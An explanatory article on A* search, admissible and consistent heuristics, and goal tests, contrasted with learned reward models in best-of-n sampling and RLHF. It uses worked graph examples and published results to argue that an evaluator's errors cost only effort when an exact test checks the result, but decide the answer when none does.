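# Admissible heuristics, goal tests and learned rewards: when an evaluator's errors cost time and when they become the answer

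## Guiding a search and judging its result

Heuristic search is a family of methods in artificial intelligence for finding a sequence of steps from a starting situation to a goal. These methods use a heuristic, an estimate of how far each situation is from the goal, to choose where to look first. A separate goal test checks whether a situation is a solution. A bad heuristic can waste a great deal of time and lead to a longer path than necessary, but it cannot make the program accept a wrong situation as a solution, because only the goal test determines that.

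Much of modern AI works differently because developers often cannot write a goal test for what they want, such as a good summary or a helpful reply. Instead, they train a model to predict human judgements and use its score, called a learned reward, as the target. This score both guides the system and determines which outputs count as good, so the system may deliver an output whose score is mistakenly high. An evaluator is anything that assigns scores to states, plans or outputs. The difference matters for AI safety because the harm an imperfect evaluator can do depends on what other checks the result must pass.

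### A search problem

Route finding on a computer map is the usual first example of a search problem, and *Problem Solving as Search*, a section of David Poole and Alan Mackworth's textbook on artificial intelligence, starts from it. In a simple version, each state is a town where the driver might be. An action is a drive along one road to a neighbouring town, and its cost is the road's length. Given a start and a goal, the problem is to find a sequence of actions that leads from one to the other, with the smallest total cost if possible.

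Someone has to choose the costs that a route search minimises. These could be distance, time, fuel, or some mixture of time, tolls and scenery. Distance is the easiest to work with because maps already contain it and it rarely changes. The search program's guarantees hold only for the chosen costs, so even a correct shortest route can be wrong for a driver who wanted to avoid the motorway.

The textbook also points out that a program usually starts with a description that lets it recognise a solution, but no method for producing one. It therefore takes a state, generates all the states one action away, and repeats. Each such step is a node expansion, and the number of expansions is the usual measure of effort. On a large map, a program searching without guidance would expand a huge number of towns in the wrong direction. *A Formal Basis for the Heuristic Determination of Minimum Cost Paths*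 (Hart, Nilsson and Raphael, 1968), which introduced the search algorithm A*, proposed the straight-line distance to the destination as a guide. No road between two towns is shorter than the straight line, so this estimate never exceeds the true remaining distance. A heuristic with that property is called admissible.

An admissible heuristic can still be badly wrong. Suppose two towns are each 20 km from the start. The first is 30 km from the destination in a straight line, but it is across an estuary with no bridge, and the drive round is 110 km. The second is 45 km from the destination in a straight line and 50 km by road. A program that adds the distance driven to the estimated distance remaining gets 50 for the estuary town and 65 for the other, so it tries the estuary town first. The road from there leads 40 km round the shore to a village that is still 35 km from the destination in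 a straight line, which brings the sum to 95. The program then goes back to the second town and finds the 70 km route. The heuristic underestimated the distance from the estuary town by 80 km, but the error only caused a little unnecessary exploration.

*Informed (Heuristic) Search*, from the same textbook, has a more extreme example. One place in its example graph has an estimate of 3, tied for the lowest of any place except the goal, but no path leads from it to the goal. The program selects this place early, finds no neighbours, and drops it. A low estimate never makes the program stop. The book's code tests for the goal with a yes-or-no function that is separate from the heuristic.

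### Who looks and who decides

An evaluator can guide a search or judge its result. Puzzle-solving programs keep these jobs separate even when the heuristic is learned. *The DeepXube Software Package for Solving Pathfinding Problems with Learned Heuristic Functions* (Agostinelli, 2026) describes a program in which a neural network learns to estimate the remaining cost and a search algorithm uses those estimates. The user has to supply the rules of the problem: how to generate instances, which actions are available, what each action leads to and costs, and a function named "is_solved" that checks whether a state meets a goal. The network never replaces that function. In chemical synthesis, the goal can be a list of properties that a molecule should have rather than a known state. Any molecule with those properties then passes the test, even if nobody had it in mind beforehand.

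DeepCubeA, an earlier solver, solved every cube in its test set and found a shortest solution for 60.3% of them, according to *Solving the Rubik's cube with deep reinforcement learning and search* by Agostinelli, McAleer and colleagues. It still solved the other cubes, but with more turns than necessary, partly because the network's estimates are not admissible. Sahay (2026) notes in *Learning Empirically Admissible Neural Heuristics for Combinatorial Search* that networks of this type regularly overestimate the remaining distance to the goal, and that the search then loses its guarantee of a shortest path.

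In best-of-n sampling, the reward model both guides the search and judges its result. A language model writes n answers to the same prompt, the reward model scores each one, and the user receives the answer with the highest score. The answers are independent draws from the same model, so any guidance comes from the same ranking that picks the final answer. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) defines a reward model as a function for which, on any given prompt, responses with higher scores are preferable to responses with lower ones. A trained reward model fits this definition only roughly, and the procedure has no later step that would catch its errors.

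*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) measures how often reward models give the right answer the top score out of four. In most categories only one answer is right, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. In one category, each prompt included an explicit instruction, such as to answer without the letter u, and three of the four answers broke it. The model with the best overall average picked the answer that followed the instruction 66.3% of the time here, so best-of-four selection would have given the user an answer that broke it in about a third of cases. The benchmark is deliberately hard, and the error rate in ordinary use may well be lower. But a few lines of code can check for the letter u, and Malik and colleagues used such code to sort the answers, so the reward model was standing in for a goal test that already existed for that part of the task.

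### How people's choices become a score

Reward models were developed because people can often recognise good behaviour without being able to demonstrate it or write a formula for it. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of video clips, one or two seconds long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game, and asked which clip was better. A typical answer took three to five seconds. A neural network then learned to assign rewards that accounted for the choices, while a second network learned to behave in ways that earned those rewards. Each experiment with human feedback took between half an hour and five hours of a person's time.

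The step from choices to numbers works much like Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. Write r(A) and r(B) for the scores of two outputs. The standard assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, is that a person prefers A with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of three points gives about 95%. Training adjusts the network until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as closely as possible.

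Only the differences between scores matter in that formula, so adding the same amount to every score leaves the fit unchanged, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The score therefore can't serve as a goal test on its own. Comparisons teach a model which of two answers is better, but they don't set a score above which an answer is acceptable. If all n candidates are bad, best-of-n still returns the one with the highest score, unless someone separately sets a threshold for rejecting it.

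In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues applied the method to text. They collected 64,832 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts and fitted a reward model to them. They then used its score in the first of the two standard ways, as the target for reinforcement learning. The language model writes a summary, the reward model scores the whole summary, and the training algorithm changes the language model's weights to make high-scoring summaries more likely. A penalty for drifting away from the original model keeps the summaries close to the kind the reward model was trained on. The learned reward was a useful target even though it was imperfect. People preferred the summaries of a model with 1.3 billion parameters to the human-written reference summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model roughly ten times as large that had only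 learned to imitate human summaries.

Best-of-n, the second way to use a reward model, works at run time. The language model generates n answers without any change to its weights, and the reward model picks among them. Liu and colleagues call the reward model a reranker in this role. Every use takes enough compute to generate n answers, and each additional candidate improves the expected score by less than the one before. Reinforcement learning does its extra computation once, during training, and whatever the language model learns from the scores, including their mistakes, then shapes every later answer.

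### Reward, value and true value

*Introduction*, the opening chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, distinguishes reward from the value function. Reward is the number a system receives at each step, and it defines the goal. The value function predicts the total reward the system will receive from a given state onward, so values depend on rewards. A state that brings little reward itself can still have a high value if rewarding states tend to follow it.

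In the route problem, each kilometre driven is a small negative reward, and the value of a town is minus the distance still to go. A heuristic is thus an estimate of a value function with the sign reversed. This is a large part of why its errors do so little harm, since a wrong estimate of the remaining distance doesn't change the roads or the destination.

A learned reward judges the result, as a goal test does. In their summarisation work, Stiennon and colleagues used separate networks for judging and guiding. The reward model scored finished summaries, while a value network predicted during training what score the finished summary would receive. The value network started as a copy of the reward model and was then updated separately. An error in the value network makes training less effective at raising the score, whereas an error in the reward model changes the objective of training. Even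 a perfect value network would only predict the mistaken score more accurately.

An output's true value is how good it is by the standard the designers care about, whether or not anyone can measure it. Liu and colleagues write it as a utility that nobody observes, and treat the learned reward as a surrogate for it. For the summaries, the standard was how faithfully a summary conveys the post to someone who reads only the summary. The researchers could not judge tens of thousands of pairs themselves, so they hired labellers, whose choices matched the researchers' own about 77% of the time. The researchers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. The reward model therefore learned from people who only approximated the researchers' judgment, and the researchers themselves did not always agree on which summary met the standard better. The score can still be useful, but nobody can check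 it against the true value as one can check whether a cube is solved.

### Three kinds of loss

Hart, Nilsson and Raphael listed the ways in which a search can fail to deliver a cheapest path. It can stop at a state that is not a goal, it can run for ever, or it can stop at a goal that it reached by too costly a path. With slight adjustment these give three losses that a bad evaluator might cause:

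- more effort, as with the detour to the estuary town, and in the extreme a search that never ends;
- a worse but valid solution, as with the cubes that DeepCubeA solved in more turns than necessary;
- a result that is no solution, as with the answer that contains the forbidden letter.

The three cases differ greatly in seriousness. The first is usually visible, because someone is waiting. The second may go unnoticed, but the user still has a working route or a solved cube. In the third, the user has something that looks like an answer, and because the evaluator ranked it highest, the error can't be detected from its score.

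For maps and puzzles, it is fairly clear which guarantees of search depend on the quality of the estimate, which depend on the goal test, and what is left of them without the test. For open-ended tasks, the line between the second loss (a worse solution) and the third (no solution at all) is a matter of judgement. A dull summary is a worse solution, one that makes up facts is arguably not a solution, and many summaries fall somewhere between. A reward model scores all of them on a single scale.

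Some developers now train directly on a test when they can write one. Liu and colleagues describe reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, in which a program checks a mathematical answer or runs a piece of code and returns a 1 or a 0. The main difficulty then shifts from estimating what people want back to the search effort needed to find any output that passes, since such outputs may be rare. The method works only for tasks whose results a program can check, and the check may not cover tone, safety or most of what makes a reply helpful.

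## How A* works and what its goal test guarantees

A* uses the heuristic's estimate and the goal test in separate steps, so it is fairly easy to see which of its guarantees would still hold if the estimate were bad.

### The four steps

A* keeps track of open states, meaning states that it has reached but not yet expanded. For each open state n it adds two numbers:

f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

Here g(n) is the cost of the cheapest path from the start to n that the search has found so far, and h(n) is the heuristic's estimate of the remaining cost. The sum, which was 20 + 30 = 50 for the estuary town, estimates the total cost of a solution that passes through n. After expanding a state, A* marks it as closed. In the version that Hart, Nilsson and Raphael gave in 1968, the algorithm has four steps:

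1. Mark the start as open and calculate its f.
2. Select the open state with the smallest f. Break ties in any way, but always in favour of a goal.
3. If the selected state belongs to the set of goals, stop.
4. Otherwise close the state and generate its successors. Calculate f for each one, and mark it as open unless it is already closed. Reopen a closed successor if its f is now smaller than when A* closed it. Go back to step 2.

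A* also stores, for each state, the state before it on the shortest known path. Once A* stops at a goal, it follows these records back to the start to recover the route. If it runs out of open states, it reports failure.

The heuristic h(n) influences the order in which step 2 selects states. It doesn't affect the check in step 3, which only tests whether a state is in the set of goal states, or which moves are legal in step 4. A bad estimate can therefore change when a state is tested, but not whether it passes.

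A reader can follow the steps by hand on a small graph. One-way roads lead from the start S to A (cost 1), B (cost 2) and D (cost 1). Two more lead to the goal G, one from A (cost 4) and one from B (cost 2). D is a dead end. The two solutions are S-A-G at cost 5 and S-B-G at cost 4.

| State | Estimate h | True remaining cost |
|---|---|---|
| S | 1 | 4 |
| A | 3 | 4 |
| B | 2 | 2 |
| D | 0 | infinite |
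| G | 0 | 0 |

A* first expands S, which gives D an f of 1 + 0 = 1, A an f of 1 + 3 = 4 and B an f of 2 + 2 = 4. D has the smallest f, so A* expands it next and finds no successors. A and B are now tied. If A* expands A first, it reaches G at cost 5 and adds G to the open states with f = 5. B still has f = 4, so A* expands B next and finds a path to G of cost 4. It then selects G, which passes the goal test, and returns S-B-G. The search expanded four states (S, D, A and B). With a perfect heuristic, A* would have expanded only S and B.

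A* generated G when it expanded A, but it didn't stop there, because step 3 tests a state only when step 2 selects it. A search that stopped as soon as it generated a goal would have returned S-A-G, which is valid but has a cost of 5. Holte (2010), in *Common Misconceptions Concerning Heuristic Search*, describes this timing of the test as the difference between A* and breadth-first search, which stops at the first goal it generates. The goal test thus ensures that A* returns a solution, and waiting to test a state until it is selected helps keep that solution's cost low.

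### Admissible and consistent heuristics

Write h*(n) for the true cheapest remaining cost from n. Admissibility then means that

h(n) ≤ h*(n) for every state n.

The estimates in the table meet this condition. No path leads from D to the goal, so the true remaining cost from D is infinite, and any finite estimate for D is admissible, including 0.

Consistency is a stricter condition on neighbouring states. If a step from n to n′ costs c(n, n′), a consistent heuristic satisfies

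h(n) ≤ c(n, n′) + h(n′).

A heuristic is consistent if no step reduces the estimate by more than the step costs. Straight-line distance is consistent because driving 10 km along a road can't bring anyone more than 10 km closer to the destination. A consistent heuristic that is 0 at every goal is admissible. Along any path to a goal, the estimate falls to 0, and each step can lower it by at most that step's cost, so the estimate at the start can't exceed the cost of the whole path.

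In *LeanPlan*, Pereira, Corrêa and colleagues (2026) used this argument in machine-checked proofs that heuristics are admissible. They had a language model write both a heuristic for a family of planning problems and a proof in Lean, a programming language that can check mathematical proofs. In one family, a lift has to take passengers to their floors, and every action costs 1. The heuristic counts two actions (boarding and leaving) for each passenger still waiting, one for each passenger aboard, and one for each floor other than the current one where someone has to get on or off.

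Suppose the lift is at floor 1 and a single passenger wants to go from floor 2 to floor 3. The estimate is 2 + 0 + 2 = 4, which matches the four actions in the shortest plan: move, board, move, leave. More generally, one move reaches at most one of the required floors, and boarding or leaving lowers the passenger count by exactly one. So no action can lower the estimate by more than 1, which makes the heuristic consistent. The estimate is also 0 once everyone has arrived. The proof covers buildings of any size, provided the problem meets certain conditions, which the planner checks before it starts.

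Learned heuristics rarely come with a proof of this kind. Sahay trained a network with a penalty up to 100 times larger for overestimates than for underestimates. He then took the largest excess he could detect on a set of scrambled puzzles and subtracted it from every estimate. He observed no overestimates in later tests, but testing sampled states doesn't rule them out elsewhere.

The reopening rule in step 4 matters when an admissible heuristic is inconsistent. Holte gives an example in which the start has a road of cost 1 to a state P and a road of cost 9 to a state Q. P leads to R at cost 1, Q leads to R at cost 9, and R leads to the goal at cost 99. The estimates are 99 for P, 11 for Q and 0 for R. None is too high, but they are inconsistent because the estimate falls by 99 between P and R, a step that costs only 1. A* expands Q first, reaches R at a cost of 18 and closes it. It later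 expands P and finds a path to R of cost 2, so it reopens R and returns the cheapest path to the goal, at cost 101. Without reopening, it would have returned a path of cost 117.

Some programs skip reopening anyway to save time. Valenzano, Sturtevant and Schaeffer proved in *Worst-Case Solution Quality Analysis When Not Re-Expanding Nodes in Best-First Search* that the returned path then exceeds the optimal cost by at most the sum of the amounts by which the heuristic violates consistency at each step of a cheapest path. Even with an admissible heuristic, the cost of the returned path can grow with the square of the optimal cost. If the heuristic is consistent, A* never needs to reopen a state, because it has always found the cheapest path to a state by the time it closes that state.

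### The proof in three cases

Hart, Nilsson and Raphael proved that A* with an admissible heuristic returns a lowest-cost path whenever a path to a goal exists. They assumed that every step costs at least some fixed positive amount. Their proof rules out three kinds of failure in turn, and only one of these cases depends on the heuristic being admissible.

They began with a fact about the open states. Write C* for the cost of a cheapest solution, and pick one path with that cost. At any time before the search ends, some open state n′ on this path has a correct g, meaning that A* has already found the cheapest way to reach it. To see why, take the last state along the path that A* has closed with a correct g. Expanding it also gave the next state on the path a correct g, and this next state must still be open, or it would itself have been the last one. (If A* has not closed anything yet, n′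 is simply the start.) With an admissible heuristic,

f(n′) = g(n′) + h(n′) ≤ g(n′) + h*(n′) = C*.

So there is always an open state on a cheapest path whose f is no larger than C*.

A* can't return a state that is not a goal, because step 3 is the only step that ends the search with a result, and it does so only for members of the goal set. The original proof covers this case in one sentence and doesn't mention h, so it would hold even if the estimates were random or chosen to mislead the search.

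A* must eventually stop. Every step adds at least a fixed amount to g, so any state enough steps away from the start has a g, and therefore an f, above C*. A* never expands such a state, because an open state with an f of at most C* is always available. It can expand only the finitely many states closer to the start, and it can reopen each of them only finitely many times, because there are only finitely many paths to it within that distance.

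Hart, Nilsson and Raphael relied on admissibility in this second case, but the conclusion holds without it. Dechter and Pearl's *Generalized Best-First Search Strategies and the Optimality of A\** lists as a known result that A* ends for every non-negative heuristic if there is a path to a goal, even when the graph is infinite. If the estimates are finite, the largest f along any given solution path is also finite, and until the search ends, some open state always has an f no larger than that. But along an endless path, f eventually exceeds every limit because g keeps growing.

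Finally, suppose that A* stopped at a goal t that it had reached by a suboptimal path. The estimate at a goal is 0, so f(t) = g(t), which is larger than C*. But just before the search stopped, there was an open state n′ with an f of at most C*, so step 2 would have selected n′ instead of t. This contradiction completes the proof. Admissibility is essential here because if the heuristic overestimated the remaining cost from n′, f(n′) could exceed f(t), and A* would then stop at t before exploring the optimal path.

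The goal test therefore ensures that any solution A* returns reaches the goal, and an admissible heuristic ensures that the solution is optimal. An overestimate can make A* return a solution that uses more money, fuel, or whatever else the search was supposed to minimise than necessary, so the common summary that a bad heuristic only slows the search is right only for underestimates.

The computer-checked proofs by Pereira and colleagues are divided in the same way. One theorem establishes that, whatever the heuristic, any plan their A* returns can be carried out from the initial state and ends in a goal. A separate theorem establishes that the plan is optimal if the heuristic is admissible and is 0 at every goal.

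People can therefore use heuristics from a source they have little reason to trust. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*, asked language models to write heuristics as Python code, 25 for each family of problems, and kept the one that solved the most training problems. Depending on the model, between 8.5% and 64.5% of the heuristics crashed on every training problem. Every plan the planner found was still valid, because the planner itself generated the moves and checked the goal. Language models that wrote plans directly had often produced invalid ones. The planner used greedy best-first search, which ignores g and selects the state with the lowest h, so it gave no guarantee about plan length.

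### What the goal test leaves unchecked

The goal test checks only what the search finds, so it can't catch the error when a bad heuristic makes the search report that there is no solution. Many programs let a heuristic return infinity for a dead end and then discard that state for good. Valenzano and colleagues' results allow overestimates of any finite size, but they have to assume that the heuristic never returns infinity for a state from which a goal is reachable. If a heuristic wrongly returned infinity for both A and B in the small graph, such a program would expand S and D and then report failure.

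In one of the problem families that Pereira and colleagues used, a worker walks along a one-way path, picks up spanners that each work only once, and must tighten some nuts at the end. The heuristic returns infinity when there are too few spanners in hand and ahead to tighten the remaining nuts. This avoids a great deal of pointless search, but a mistake in the count could remove the only route to a solution.

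Pereira and colleagues proved their heuristics admissible, which rules out such mistakes in principle. But their program represents infinity as 2^40, a number far above the cost of any plan in their experiments, so a state it discards might still have a plan that costs more than that. When the search runs out of states, the program therefore reports only that it found no plan, not that none exists.

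### What an overestimate can cost

If the estimate for B rises from 2 to 6 and the rest of the small graph stays the same, A* gives B an f of 2 + 6 = 8 after expanding S. It expands D and A as before and reaches G through A, with f = 5. G now has the smallest f, so A* selects it, finds that it is a goal, and returns S-A-G at cost 5. It never expands B, so it never finds the path of cost 4. The search takes one fewer expansion than it did with an estimate of 2, and there is no sign that anything went wrong.

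A smaller overestimate would have done no harm. As long as the estimate for B is below 3, its f is below 5, and A* expands B before it selects G. The overestimate has to be at least as large as the difference in cost between the two routes before it can change the result. Something similar holds in general. When A* stops with a path of cost C, the open state n on a cheapest path must have an f of at least C, or A* would have selected it first. It follows that

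C − C* ≤ h(n) − h*(n).

The extra cost is therefore at most the overestimate at a single state on a cheapest path. In the example, the overestimate at B was 4 and the extra cost was 1. Valenzano and colleagues derive a more general bound, which adds a term for searches that don't reopen states.

Dechter and Pearl give another bound on the cost, which holds for any heuristic. Each path to a goal has a peak, the largest f along it, and the path that A* returns costs no more than the smallest of these peaks. With the raised estimate, f along S-A-G is 1, 4 and 5, so the peak is 5. Along S-B-G, f is 1, 8 and 4, so the peak is 8. The bound is therefore 5, which equals the cost of the path that the search returned.

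These results explain the damage but help little beforehand unless someone knows how large the overestimates are. If the road from A to G cost 1,000 and the estimate for B were 5,000, A* would return a path of cost 1,001 when one of cost 4 existed. No fixed multiple of the optimal cost limits the cost of the returned path for all heuristics. A user could still follow the returned path to the goal, though.

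People often accept some overestimation on purpose because it speeds up the search. Weighted A* does this in a controlled way. It starts from an admissible heuristic and multiplies it by a weight w of at least 1:

f(n) = g(n) + w·h(n)

A larger weight makes the search favour states that seem close to a goal. The weighted estimate can be too high, but the path that the search returns costs at most w times the optimum. The proof again uses an open state n′ on a cheapest path with a correct g. When the search stops at a goal with a path of cost C, step 2 has preferred that goal to n′, so

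C ≤ g(n′) + w·h(n′) ≤ g(n′) + w·h*(n′) ≤ w·(g(n′) + h*(n′)) = w·C*.

With w = 1.5, for example, the route is never more than 50% longer than the shortest one. This limit depends on the original heuristic being admissible, because multiplying an estimate that may already be far too high guarantees no such limit.

The actual loss is usually much smaller than the bound allows. Holte, Majadas and colleagues (2019), in *Error Analysis and Correction for Weighted A*'s Suboptimality (Extended Version)*, ran weighted A* on 568 planning problems with six admissible heuristics and weights from 1.2 to 16. For five of the heuristics, the median solution was optimal at every weight. For the sixth, the median cost rose to 1.1 times the optimum at a weight of 16. One reason is that the last step of the proof multiplies g(n′) by w only to simplify the algebra. Since g(n′) is the known cost of the path so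 far, it contains no estimation error, and the bound therefore allows for a loss that often can't occur.

In the small graph with w = 2, the original estimates give A an f of 7 and B an f of 6, so the search expands B before A and returns the path of cost 4 after three expansions. The bound would have allowed a cost of 8. But Holte and colleagues selected problems that every combination of heuristic and weight could solve within their time and memory limits, and harder problems might show larger losses. They also note that the cost can reach exactly w times the optimum in constructed examples.

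### The same search without a goal test

We now return to the original estimates, with h(B) = 2, and change only step 3. The program stops if the selected state n has h(n) = 0, instead of checking whether n belongs to the goal set. This shortcut might look reasonable, because an estimate of 0 suggests that no distance is left.

The search expands S and then selects D, which has the smallest f. The estimate for D is 0, so the program stops and returns S-D as its solution, with a cost of 1, even though D is a dead end. The same wrong estimate that caused one wasted expansion under the proper goal test now determines the answer. The reported cost is a quarter of the lowest cost of any real solution, so anyone who judged the result by its numbers would think the search had done unusually well.

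The heuristic here still meets every condition that guarantees a cheapest path in ordinary A*, since it is admissible, consistent and 0 at the goal. These conditions don't guarantee a cheapest path with the modified step 3, because they also allow a heuristic to be 0 at other states. In the most extreme case, an admissible heuristic returns 0 everywhere. A* with a goal test still finds a cheapest path using this heuristic, but searches more. With the modified step 3, the program would stop at the start and return an empty route.

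Underestimating the remaining cost is harmless in A* only because the goal test, not the heuristic estimate h, decides when to stop. If the search is modified so that h also decides when to stop, underestimates become the dangerous kind of error because they make a state look closer to the goal than it is. A learned reward that picks the final answer plays much the same role as h in this modified search.

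The shortcut would be safe if the heuristic were 0 at goals and nowhere else. A perfect heuristic has this property when every step has a positive cost. But any heuristic with this property already contains an exact goal test, and someone would have to verify that it does. Corrêa and colleagues included the property in the checklist they gave their language models. In their planner, a heuristic that lacked it could slow the search but could not make the planner accept a wrong plan.

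### Exact for the problem as written

A goal test is exact only relative to a description of the problem. If the description is wrong, A* can return a path that passes every check but doesn't work in the real world. For example, if a map still includes a demolished bridge, A* can return a route across it that is valid according to the map. Hart, Nilsson and Raphael wrote that an investigator's first responsibility is to make sure the model represents the real problem well enough for the purpose.

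Pereira and colleagues found such an error in a benchmark from the 2023 International Planning Competition. In one family of problems, robots move over a grid of floor tiles and paint them. The file for one training problem placed a robot on a tile and also listed that tile as clear, so another robot could move onto it. A plan that used this move would be valid according to the file, and a goal test based on the same file would not reject it. The planner detected the contradiction only because it checks the conditions its proofs depend on before it searches. The competition's organisers have since corrected the file.

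Such checks catch only mistakes that somebody thought to exclude. Pereira and colleagues warn that an inaccurate model can still lead to plans that are unsafe or unnecessarily costly in the real system. They also assume in their proofs that the program reads the problem file correctly and that their formal definitions match the planning language's meaning.

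## What a wrong heuristic costs when the outcome is still checked

If the problem file is correct and the goal test is exact, an admissible heuristic can do little harm except waste effort. But it can waste so much that the search never finishes, and in some common problems this happens even when every estimate is almost right.

### Almost perfect estimates

Helmert and Röger (2007), in *How Good is Almost Perfect?*, calculated how much work A* has to do with a heuristic that is better than planners can usually hope for. Their heuristic falls short of the true remaining cost by the same small number c at every state:

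h(n) = max(h*(n) − c, 0)

The maximum only keeps the estimate from dropping below 0. A fast way to compute such estimates for the hardest problem families in the early planning competitions would prove that P = NP, which few computer scientists expect.

To guarantee that a plan of cost C* is the cheapest, A* has to expand every state whose f is below C*, because any of them might lie on a cheaper plan. With this heuristic, the condition f(n) < C* becomes

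g(n) + h*(n) < C* + c

The left side is the length of the shortest plan that passes through n. If c is 0, no state meets the condition, and with good tie-breaking A* can walk straight to the goal. If c is 1, A* has to expand every state on every shortest plan. If c is 3, it also has to expand the states on plans that are one or two steps longer. (The only exceptions are states that take C* steps or more to reach.)

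In Gripper, a standard test problem, a robot with two arms carries balls from one room to another, up to two at a time. Picking up a ball, dropping a ball and changing rooms each take one step. Moving 16 balls takes 16 pick-ups, 16 drops, eight trips and seven returns, for a total of 47 steps.

| Balls | Steps in shortest plan | Reachable states | Expansions needed, error 1 | Expansions needed, error 3 |
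|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 11 | 256 | 125 | 246 |
| 8 | 23 | 11,776 | 5,885 | 11,758 |
| 12 | 35 | 376,832 | 188,413 | 376,806 |
| 16 | 47 | 10,092,544 | 5,046,269 | 10,092,510 |

With 16 balls, A* must expand about 5.0 million states if the heuristic's estimate is one step too low. If the estimate is three steps too low, A* must expand all but 34 of the 10.1 million reachable states, almost as many as a search with no heuristic.

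The numbers are so large because almost every state is on a good plan. The robot can deliver the balls in any order without lengthening the plan, as long as it takes two at a time. There are 32,768 ways to choose an even number of balls from 16, and nearly every choice is a stage of some shortest plan. These stages are equivalent, but A* treats each as a separate state. The other half of the states have an odd number of balls in each room. The robot reaches them by crossing with a single ball, which adds only two steps, so A* searches them too when the error is 3.

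Guaranteeing the shortest plan takes this extra work, which is unnecessary if any valid plan will do. FF, a planner that doesn't guarantee the shortest plan, solved all 20 Gripper tasks in the standard set within a few milliseconds, while two of the best optimal planners of the time solved at most eight. Helmert and Röger argue that the hard part of optimal planning is proving that no shorter plan exists, and that beyond a certain point a better heuristic hardly helps with this. In Gripper, treating the balls as interchangeable helps much more, because the effort then grows only modestly with the number of balls.

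Blocksworld, in which a robot arm rearranges stacks of blocks, behaves similarly. To move the top block of a tower to the bottom with a heuristic that is off by 1, A* has to expand at least 254 states if there are 8 blocks and at least 2,605,384 if there are 14. Helmert and Röger chose these tasks to demonstrate this growth, and Blocksworld tasks from competitions show it less clearly. An earlier analysis by Ira Pohl found that with a constant error, the effort grows only in proportion to the length of the solution. But Pohl assumed that the search space has a single goal and that only one path leads to each state, which is rarely true of planning problems.

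### One large error

A heuristic can ruin a search even if it is wrong only in some states. *Cost-Based Heuristic Search is Sensitive to the Ratio of Operator Costs* (Wilt and Ruml, 2011) studies a sliding-tile puzzle in which the 14 and the 15 have to change places. The heuristic adds up how far each tile is from its proper position, but it leaves out the extra moves needed to get one of the two tiles out of the other's way.

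When every move costs 1, moving the 14 aside raises f by 2, because the move itself adds 1 and the tile's greater distance from its place adds another 1. A* solved this version after 76,599 expansions. Wilt and Ruml then changed only the costs, so that moving a tile costs the square of its number. Moving the 14 aside now raises f by 2 × 14² = 392, while moving the 1 out of place raises it by only 2. A* therefore works through a huge number of arrangements of the low-numbered tiles before it tries moving the 14 aside, which the solution requires. It had expanded 3,575,939 states without finding a solution when the run ended.

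Wilt and Ruml also give a lower bound for this effect. Suppose that A* expands a state with an error of ε, and that b different actions of cost δ are always available after it. If a single action can change the heuristic by no more than its own cost, the error adds at least

b^(ε/2δ)

states to the search, unless dead ends or repeated states cut it short. With b = 2 and δ = 1, an error of 20 adds about a thousand states, and an error of 40 adds about a million.

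Two searches that don't guarantee the lowest-cost solution did solve the high-cost version of the puzzle. Weighted A* with a weight of 3 found a solution with a cost of 2,884, and greedy search, which ranks states only by h, found one with a cost of 6,272. Both solutions put every tile in its place, though they may be far from the lowest possible cost. On a computer with limited memory, the alternative was no solution.

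Every real search has limited time and memory. If either runs out before the search finds an answer, the heuristic's error leaves the user without one. This can be serious, for instance when an ambulance dispatcher is waiting for a route. But the dispatcher knows that the route is missing and can try something else, whereas a wrong route would send the ambulance into a dead end.

### Learned heuristics under an exact test

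DeepCubeA, whose network often overestimates the remaining distance, solved all 1,000 cubes it was given, each scrambled with at least 1,000 random turns. Its solutions averaged 21.50 turns. *Self-Supervision is All You Need for Solving Rubik's Cube* (Takano, 2021) reports that the shortest solutions average 20.64 turns, so the errors added less than one turn per cube on average. Of DeepCubeA's solutions, 60.3% were optimal, 36.4% were two turns too long, and 3.3% were four turns too long.

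Agostinelli and colleagues also compared the network's estimates with the true distances for 100,000 cubes. About a third of the estimates were too high, but only 2.6% by more than one turn. Some of the extra turns probably came from the search rather than the network, because DeepCubeA uses a form of weighted A* that counts each turn already made as 0.6 of a turn.

In return, the search is fast on hard cubes. For the three known positions that are furthest from the solution, at 26 turns, an optimal solver with 182 GB of lookup tables took almost four hours per cube on average. DeepCubeA took 19 seconds and found a shortest solution each time.

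Takano trained a network in a simpler way, to guess the last turn of a random scramble. His program undoes the guessed turns one after another, keeps a fixed number of the most promising sequences, and permanently discards the rest. When it kept 262,144 sequences, it solved every cube in the same test set in 21.26 turns on average, and 69.6% of them optimally. It needed to keep at least 128 sequences to solve them all. With fewer, a bad guess could make it discard every route to the goal, leaving the cube unsolved.

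Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp tested heuristics written by language models on 720 test tasks from eight problem families, giving the planner 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory for each task. The planner solved 373 tasks with heuristics written by DeepSeek R1 and 243 with FF's heuristic, a standard one that estimates the distance to the goal by solving a simplified task in which actions never undo anything. Blind search, which has no guidance, solved 120.

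In the tests by Corrêa and colleagues, the quality of the heuristics varied by problem. In Blocksworld, DeepSeek R1's heuristic solved 66 of 90 tasks, against 24 for the standard one. In Floortile, the floor-painting problem, it solved only 4 of 90, against 10. Heuristics from a much smaller model solved 214 tasks in total, fewer than the standard heuristic. Every plan was valid, so a poor heuristic led to fewer solved tasks or longer plans. In the lift problem, some plans found with DeepSeek R1's heuristic were as long as 1,500 steps, while none found with the standard heuristic had more than 800.

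The exact test also helped choose among the candidate heuristics for each family. Only valid plans counted on the training tasks, so a heuristic couldn't be selected just for producing overly favorable estimates. In best-of-n sampling, an inflated score is enough for a response to be selected.

A heuristic can do best on training tasks but worse than others on new ones. In *LLM-Evolved Domain-Independent Heuristics for Symbolic AI Planning*, Gestrin and Seipp (2026) had language models repeatedly rewrite heuristics meant to work for any planning problem. They scored each version by how many training tasks it solved and how fast. The version with the highest training score solved only 306 of 720 new tasks. Another version solved 368, more than any of the 19 established heuristics in the comparison, the best of which solved 352.

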